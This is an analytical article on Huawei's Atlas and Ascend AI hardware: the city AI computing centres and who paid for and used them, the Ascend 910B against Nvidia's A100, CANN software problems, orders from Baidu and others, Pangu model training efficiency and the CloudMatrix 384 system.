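Few organisations could use a thousand PFLOPS. For smaller ones, Huawei promoted the "AI computing centre", a public facility that a city would build with Ascend hardware and open to local companies and universities. The operations manager of the Wuhan centre compared it to a power plant, which saves each factory from having to buy its own generator.

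Wuhan's centre opened on 31 May 2021 with 100 PFLOPS. Construction had started in January, and Huawei says it took under 120 days, half the usual time. Synced's *Huawei’s AI Computing Center in Wuhan Begins Operation* (2021) repeated the comparison of the centre to 50,000 high-performance PCs. When Huawei launched the Atlas 900 less than two years earlier, it had equated about 262 PFLOPS with 500,000 PCs, so the Wuhan comparison assumes a PC almost four times as fast.

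Huawei gives the centre's PUE as 1.25, worse than the "less than 1.1" it had advertised for the Atlas 900. It also claims that the centre saves more than 3.4 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 390 kilowatts. But according to Huawei's data sheet, the racks for 100 PFLOPS draw at most about 260 kilowatts. The claimed saving makes sense only if it includes a lot of other equipment or later expansions.

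Other cities followed quickly. Huanqiu reported in July 2021 that Chengdu, Nanjing and Xuchang had begun building centres. Huawei signed an agreement for a centre in Dalian the same month (Zhang, 2021, *东北首个人工智能计算中心落户大连,加速打造千亿产业集群*). Wuhan completed its second phase in February 2022, and Hangzhou opened a centre in May. These dates seem to conflict with TechInsights' statement that Huawei could no longer supply Ascend 910 systems. The most likely explanation is that Huawei had a stock of chips from before the sanctions took effect.

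The centres varied in size, and most opened well below their planned capacity. The Hangzhou figures come from *杭州人工智能计算中心上线* (Qian, 2022), the Tianjin figures from *Huawei helps build a new AI computing center* (Li), and the figures for Beijing, where the centre opened in early 2023, from China Daily (2023).

| City | Announced capacity, PFLOPS | Expansion | Early users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 100 | 200 in February 2022 | More than 40 |
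| Hangzhou | 40 | 100 planned | Two universities, over ten companies |
| Tianjin | 300 planned | None given | 35 companies, 23 research institutes and universities |
| Beijing | 248 projected | 500, then 1,000 planned | 47 |

Qian describes the Hangzhou machine as an Atlas 900 with thousands of AI processors. But at 256 TFLOPS per processor, its 40 PFLOPS would take only about 156 processors, which fit in fewer than three racks. "Atlas 900" had become a name for a type of cluster of any size.

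#### Who paid

Local governments paid for most of this. Huanqiu describes the city centres as government-led investments, meant to help small and medium-sized companies that could not afford their own hardware. Wuhan's city government initiated the project there and its East Lake high-tech zone carried it out, according to China Daily's *Phase-two of Wuhan AI center begins operation* (2022). A district government, the technology-park developer ZGC Group and Huawei founded the Beijing centre. Huawei and its partners also offered to help run the centres, and Huawei had certified two Chinese IT service companies, iSoftStone's smart-city arm and Chinasoft International, as operators.

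The zone's announcements about the Wuhan AI centre did not give its cost. The nearest available figure is for the Wuhan Supercomputing Center next door. DatacenterDynamics' *Work on supercomputing center in Wuhan complete* reports that two local investment groups invested 1 billion yuan in that centre for an initial 50 petaflops. Scaling this figure would not give a reliable cost for the AI centre, because supercomputing centres normally count 64-bit operations, which need much more hardware than the 16-bit operations in Huawei's ratings.

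#### Who used them, and how much

Four months after it opened, the Wuhan centre had more than 40 users, including Wuhan University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the game-streaming company Douyu. China Daily's *Wuhan AI Computing Center leads China's computing development* (2021) reported demand of over 200 PFLOPS, twice the centre's capacity. The article, from the zone's own website, gives these figures in "petahash", a unit for cryptocurrency mining. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, count 270 users by March 2023 and 300 companies by September 2024, when capacity had reached 400 PFLOPS.

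Most of the Wuhan centre's customers probably ran small jobs. If its 270 users had shared the 200 PFLOPS equally, each would have had the equivalent of three Ascend 910s, less than half a server. At least one user was large, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which developed the Zidong Taichu model for text and images with Huawei and a Wuhan institute. Douyu used the centre to train models that improve picture quality. Wuhan University and Huawei built software there for interpreting satellite images, and the genomics institute BGI-Research used both the AI centre and its neighbour for gene analysis. The uses that the centre advertised did not include oil exploration or astronomy, which had been prominent at the launch of the Atlas 900.

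User counts don't show how busy the chips were, because a company that signed a contract and ran one experiment still counts as a user. The claim of 200 PFLOPS in demand is more relevant, but it came without occupancy figures from the authority responsible for the centre, which was planning to double it at the time. The best evidence on occupancy is much later and more general. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study by the Chinese government research institute CAICT, found that use varied widely among China's AI computing centres and that those funded by local governments and state-owned companies had the most room for improvement. The study covers centres with hardware from all makers, so some of the Atlas centres may well have been full.

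### Traffic and police video

Cameras were important in Huawei's marketing of the smaller Atlas machines. *Atlas*, Huawei's sales article on the 2018 range, describes a joint project that put Atlas 500 boxes in street cabinets or on poles beside junctions. Each box adjusted three or four traffic lights according to the traffic. Huawei's technical white paper on the Atlas 500 (2019) lists "Safe City" and "Smart Security Supervision" among the box's typical uses.

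The only documented police customer is the Shenzhen traffic police. According to Huawei, the force combined Atlas servers with other companies' software in a city-wide video cloud, which analysed footage from junctions and adjusted the traffic lights. Huawei claims that traffic flow rose by 9% and that peak-hour congestion was 15% shorter, but it does not explain how these changes were measured or which chips were in the servers.

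The gravest surveillance allegations against Huawei concern equipment other than Atlas. In *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), IPVM revealed a January 2018 test report on face-recognition software that could raise an alert when it identified a Uyghur. Huawei supplied the servers, which used Nvidia P4 cards, and the test took place before the Ascend chips were announced. Huawei replied that it was "simply a test" with no real-world use, and that it supplied only general-purpose products. *Documents link Huawei to China surveillance programs* (2021), a Washington Post investigation republished by Stars and Stripes, covers Huawei's surveillance marketing but does not mention Atlas. Huawei responded that it did not develop or sell systems aimed at any particular group.

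### How much of the demand came from the state

The state arguably created the market for the large Atlas machines. A laboratory with a national mission bought the biggest one, and city governments built most of the other known ones. The cities expected to gain from them. China Services Info's *Wuhan computing centers serve industries* (2023) cites unnamed experts who estimate that each yuan spent on computing power adds three or four yuan to GDP. The economist Liu Gang told Global Times in January 2022 that the centres would help develop smart cities and industries such as intelligent transport.

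Some customers were also part of the supply chain. Yangtze Computing, one of the nine companies that made servers with Huawei's accelerators, developed its manufacturing software at the Wuhan centre and used it in its server factory.

Public money supported the users as well as the buildings. According to Hubei Daily, Wuchang, a district of Wuhan, gave 44 companies more than 15 million yuan in "Huawei Cloud vouchers" over three years. The companies added over 10 million yuan of their own, and the district's share was about 60% of the total. The vouchers were for Huawei's cloud in general, so the companies may have spent little of the money on Atlas machines.

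But many users clearly did need computing power. Peng Cheng Laboratory could not have trained PanGu-α without thousands of accelerators. Wuhan Handleray Technology, a small company, began buying time at the Wuhan centre in 2022. A manager told China Services Info that this cost less than the alternative and sped up model training, which let the company deliver products sooner. Wuhan's expansion from 100 to 400 PFLOPS also makes it unlikely that the first machines sat idle, although a city government that valued computing power for its own sake might have expanded anyway.

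The two views are compatible, because the companies that used the centres did not choose the hardware. A company like Handleray wanted cheap computing nearby, and the city had already decided that it would run on Ascend chips. The cities and laboratories that did choose were partly attracted by a domestic supply, which was a good reason to buy Atlas machines even if Nvidia's were faster or easier to program. Hannas and colleagues quote the Wuhan project's founders, who included Huawei, as aiming for "autonomously controllable" AI. Sales in these years are therefore weak evidence of how Atlas would have done in an open market, where private customers paid the full price and could pick either make.

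## The second generation, 2023 to early 2025

While the first city centres were opening, Huawei could no longer get their chip, the Ascend 910, made. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had produced it on a 7-nanometre process. In May 2019, three months before the chip's launch, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which stops American companies from supplying a firm without a licence. TSMC could still make the chip, but in May 2020 the department extended the controls to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC stopped production later that year.

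Huawei needed at least two years to bring out a replacement. CSET found the earliest evidence of the Ascend 910B in technical documents from October 2022 and thinks sales began in early 2023. It says SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, probably made the chip with its own 7-nanometre process. But in October 2024 Reuters reported that analysts who took a 910B apart had found a die made by TSMC, so some TSMC dies had evidently reached Huawei despite the ban.

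SMIC's production was also hard to expand. Without the most advanced lithography machines, a factory has to print the finest layers of a chip in several exposures, and each extra step adds cost and a chance of defects. Fortune's *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI product* (2024) reported that Huawei wanted hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips. Huawei also needed tens of millions of smartphone processors a year, and according to CSET the two products competed for SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity.

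### The Ascend 910B

The figures for both generations come from CSET.

| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
| Working cores | 30 to 32 | 20 to 25 |
| Vector units per core | 1 | 2 |
| Highest rating, FP16 | 320 TFLOPS | 400 TFLOPS |
| On-chip memory shared by all cores | 32 MB | 192 MB |
| External memory | 32 GB | 32 or 64 GB, depending on model |
| External memory bandwidth | 1,228 GB/s | 800 or 1,600 GB/s, depending on model |

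The new chip has fewer cores than the old one, which is unusual. CSET suggests that Huawei may have kept a 32-core die and disabled the cores that SMIC's process left defective, or may have designed a smaller die to fit more on each wafer. A smaller die would not have helped much, since CSET estimates that removing six cores and changing nothing else would raise the number of dies per wafer from 120 to 131.

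A faster clock more than made up for the missing cores. CSET counts 8,704 operations per core per cycle, so twenty cores at 1.8 GHz give 313 TFLOPS, the rating of the 910B3. The matrix unit accounts for 8,192 of those operations, as it did in the first generation, and the vector units presumably account for the rest. Huawei had left the vector units out of its ratings for the first Ascend 910. CSET calculates that the old chip would have been rated at 340 TFLOPS if counted the new way, so the real improvement was about 18%, not the 25% found by comparing the published ratings.

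The memory improved more than the computing speed, which was probably the better choice, since the first chip had reached only 16% of its rated speed on ResNet-50. The memory still fell short of that on Nvidia's A100, the GPU that Huawei and its customers used for comparison. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the A100 at 312 TFLOPS, with 80 gigabytes of memory and 2.0 terabytes a second of bandwidth. On paper, then, a 910B3 could calculate as fast as an A100 but had 20% less bandwidth to supply its cores with data.

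### Bigger clusters of the same box

Huawei put the new chips into two main servers, the Atlas 800T A2 for training and the Atlas 800I A2 for inference. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a report by Huawei's Pangu Team on a language model trained with 8,192 Ascend chips, gives the best description of the training hardware in use. Each server in that cluster has eight chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. HCCS connects each chip directly to the other seven, compared with three in the first generation.

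This helps with large models, whose matrix multiplications engineers often divide among all eight chips of a server. The network between servers also doubled in speed, to 200 gigabits a second per chip.

For the inference server, memory speed matters most. To produce each token of an answer, a chip has to read all the parameters it uses. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a chip that reads 1,600 gigabytes a second can generate at most 80 tokens a second for a single user. The limit is 40 for the 910B4, which has half the bandwidth, and 100 for an A100. Serving many users at once raises the total, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them.

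In September 2023 Huawei presented a larger Atlas 900, the SuperCluster. Huawei said two layers of new switches could connect 2,250 servers, or 18,000 chips, more than four times as many as in the largest first-generation cluster. The basic design had not changed. HCCS still linked chips only within each eight-chip server, and all other traffic between chips went over Ethernet.

### Was it as good as an A100?

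Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, told a business forum in August 2023 that Huawei's chip was already as capable as the A100. According to Li (2023), in *iFlytek founder Liu Qingfeng*, he added that Huawei had sent three co-chairmen to iFlytek to work on it. Asia Business Daily's *China's AI Counterattack?* reports that the comparison was based on a training run in which a very large model took about as long to train on Huawei's hardware as on A100s. iFlytek had an interest in the result because it had been on the US Entity List since October 2019 and needed a Chinese supplier.

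Huawei's side made slightly more modest claims. In June 2024 Wang Tao, chief operating officer of an innovation centre that Huawei had founded with a district of Nanjing, gave figures that two outlets reported differently. TMTPost's *Ascend AI Computing Power Outperforms Nvidia A100, Says Huawei Executive* (2024) reports that Ascend chips train the language models Llama and BloomGPT at up to 1.1 times the A100's speed, and that iFlytek's cluster of ten thousand cards runs at 0.8 to 1.2 times. Silicon UK's *Huawei Claims AI Chip Equals Nvidia*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports 80% of an A100's performance in training large language models and a 20% lead in some other tests.

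The two versions give the same range, and the lower end is more believable because it came from a Huawei representative. A 910B was therefore probably slightly slower to slightly faster than an A100, depending on the job and on how much work had gone into the software. But the A100 dated from 2020, and its successor, the H100, has a peak of about 990 TFLOPS, more than twice that of the fastest 910B.

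### Porting and crashes

Most AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so customers had to get their models running on CANN, Huawei's counterpart, before they could compare speeds. Huawei researchers Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) state in *MindVL* that the most widely used training tools for Nvidia GPUs, such as Megatron-LM and FlashAttention, cannot run directly on Ascend chips. Huawei has written replacements, but Chen and colleagues still had to rewrite convolution, a common operation, as a matrix multiplication because CANN 8.0 ran convolutions inefficiently.

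In September 2024 the Financial Times reported customer complaints about performance and the difficulty of switching from Nvidia, according to OODA Loop's summary, *Huawei's bug-ridden software hampers China's efforts to replace Nvidia in AI*. Asia Business Daily's *"Complaints Mount" Huawei AI Chip* reported that an engineer briefed on Baidu's experience said Huawei's chips crashed frequently, and that a Huawei researcher called CANN difficult and unstable. The sources were anonymous and gave no failure rates.

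Huawei responded by stationing engineers at Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to help convert CUDA programs, and by setting up a website where developers could suggest improvements. Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in Capacity Media's *Huawei's Nvidia alternative AI chips face speed and stability issues* that this support was excellent and that CANN, introduced in 2018, was simply young. On-site engineers suit a customer with thousands of chips, but a small company renting a few servers is unlikely to get one.

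In July 2026, a university team that ran language models on 16 Ascend 910 devices gave a more precise account of such problems. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. The standard text setup used one pipeline stage, so some of the bugs appeared only when the model was split into two. One of these bugs produced wrong results without any error message. Under sustained load, device faults also occasionally stopped the service and forced a restart. After the repairs, which took considerable engineering work, one of the two models matched or exceeded its reference scores on a standard test of questions about images.

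### Orders

The best-documented purchase is Baidu's August 2023 order of 1,600 Ascend 910Bs for 200 servers. About 1,000 of the chips had arrived by October, according to a Reuters report summarised in Silicon UK's *Baidu 'Turns To Huawei' For AI Chips*. The Decoder's *Huawei steps in as Baidu's AI chip supplier amid Nvidia restrictions* gives the order's value as 450 million yuan ($62 million). That is about 281,000 yuan ($39,000) per chip, or 2.25 million yuan ($309,000) for the eight chips in each server.

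It is unclear whether the price included complete servers. If it did not, Baidu paid far more than the $10,000 to $15,000 at which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists an A100, though by then US rules had barred Nvidia from selling the A100 in China. A source told Reuters that Baidu was preparing for a future in which it might be unable to buy from Nvidia at all. The order was small compared with the thousands of Nvidia chips that Chinese technology companies usually bought.

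iFlytek's ten-thousand-card cluster was more than six times as large as Baidu's order, and CSET lists Tencent among the buyers too. Demand soon exceeded supply. News Minimalist's *Huawei's AI chips face performance issues in China* (2024), a summary of the Financial Times article, reports that Huawei had raised its Ascend prices by 20 to 30%. Su thought the sales team had long since met its targets, "largely thanks to" the US restrictions, because most customers had no better alternative.

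Wang said in 2024 that half of China's large models used Ascend hardware. He also gave occupancy rates for the city computing centres, from 80% in Hangzhou to over 99% in Shenzhen. The number of models is a poor measure of market share, since a small model counts as much as a huge one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the leading developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Baidu, still relied mainly on Nvidia.

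### Large models on the new clusters

The strongest evidence for the second generation comes from Huawei's own training runs. The Pangu Team used 8,192 chips to train Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as PanGu-Σ had used. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 10²⁵ operations. The team measured model FLOPs utilisation, the share of the chips' rated peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic, at 43% at first and over 52% after further work. At 52%, the training would take 10 to 13 weeks, depending on which version of the 910B the team used.

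Much of the tuning was about idle time. The team made 128 copies of the model, each spread over 64 chips, with eight pipeline stages of eight chips each. A copy works through its share of the examples in small portions. At the start of a step the later stages have nothing to do, and at the end the earlier ones have finished. With *p* stages and *n* portions, the idle share is

(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n).

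For most of the training, each step used 2,048 text sequences, or 16 for each copy. With eight stages and 16 portions, the chips would have been idle for 7 ÷ 23, or 30%, of the time. The team therefore gave each chip six short, separate runs of layers instead of one long one. Work reaches the last chip sooner this way, which has the same effect as multiplying *n* by six and reduces the idle share to 7 ÷ 103, or 6.8%. The later gains came partly from combining matrix multiplications with data transfers, so that chips could calculate during the transfers.

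The 52% utilisation is far above the 13 to 19% in the first-generation image tests, but only part of the increase comes from the hardware. Language models of this kind consist largely of big matrix multiplications, which suit the cube units much better than the layers of ResNet-50 do.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), also by the Pangu Team, describes a different type of model, a "mixture of experts" with 718 billion parameters. Its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. This saves arithmetic, but the chosen experts may be on other servers, so the tokens have to cross the slower Ethernet links, which were the clusters' main weakness. Utilisation was 18.9% on about 4,000 chips.

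The team raised it to 30.0% on about 6,000, which increased the output per chip by 60%. In one of the main changes, chips in matching positions on different servers first share their tokens over Ethernet, and each server then distributes them to its own experts over HCCS. This keeps most of the traffic on the fast links. The team also designed the model to suit the hardware, simulating about 10,000 possible designs on the Ascend 910B and choosing matrix sizes that divide evenly into the cube unit's 16-by-16 blocks. Customers who bring a finished model to an Atlas cluster can't tailor its design this way, so they should expect less than 30%.

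Outside Huawei, the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-Image in January 2026, an image generator that is especially good at rendering text. According to *Refining Words in Pictures*, Zhipu presented it as the first open-source model of its kind trained entirely on Chinese hardware, the Atlas 800T A2. MindSpore's *智谱联合昇腾+昇思，开源首个自主创新算力底座训练的多模态SOTA模型* (2026) reports that Zhipu trained the autoregressive part, which plans the picture step by step, on Atlas servers, but does not say where it trained the second part, which fills in the detail.

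GLM-Image shows that a customer could train a competitive model on A2 servers, but not how efficiently, because Z.ai did not disclose how many chips it used. According to MindSpore, the Ascend chips had to wait because the general-purpose processors could not issue instructions fast enough, and preparing several instructions at once made training 20% faster.

### CloudMatrix 384 and the remaining A2 servers

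CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei introduced in April 2025, extended the fast links between chips beyond a single eight-chip server. It connects 384 Ascend 910C chips through one network, called Unified Bus, so that they work much like one large server. The hardware is also sold as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. Lockwood's online reference on Ascend chips lists its price as $8.2 million and its peak speed as 300 PFLOPS, or 781 TFLOPS per chip, almost twice the rating of the fastest 910B. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (Tan, 2025) gives a total link bandwidth of 269 terabytes a second, or 700 gigabytes per chip. The same slide lists 2.8 terabytes per chip, which does not fit the total and is probably a mistake for terabits in each direction. An A2 chip's Ethernet port carries 50 gigabytes a second, counting both directions, so a 910C can exchange data with chips in other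 servers 14 times as fast. The drawback is power consumption, which Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* puts at 3.9 times that of Nvidia's comparable GB200 system, for 1.7 times the peak speed by Tan's figures.

According to Lockwood, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of the new SuperPoDs by September 2026. Together they would contain over 384,000 chips if each were full size. The next chip, the Ascend 950, was also in commercial use. SuperPoDs had replaced the A2 servers for large new clusters.

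Indirect evidence suggests these servers were still in use in January 2026. When GLM-Image came out that month, MindSpore linked to a ready-made software package for running it on the Atlas 800I A2, which would make little sense if few customers still had one. Owners also have a reason to keep them, because new Ascend chips are scarce and a working server with eight older ones is still worth running. Demand in China is so high that Huawei has held back from a full expansion abroad.
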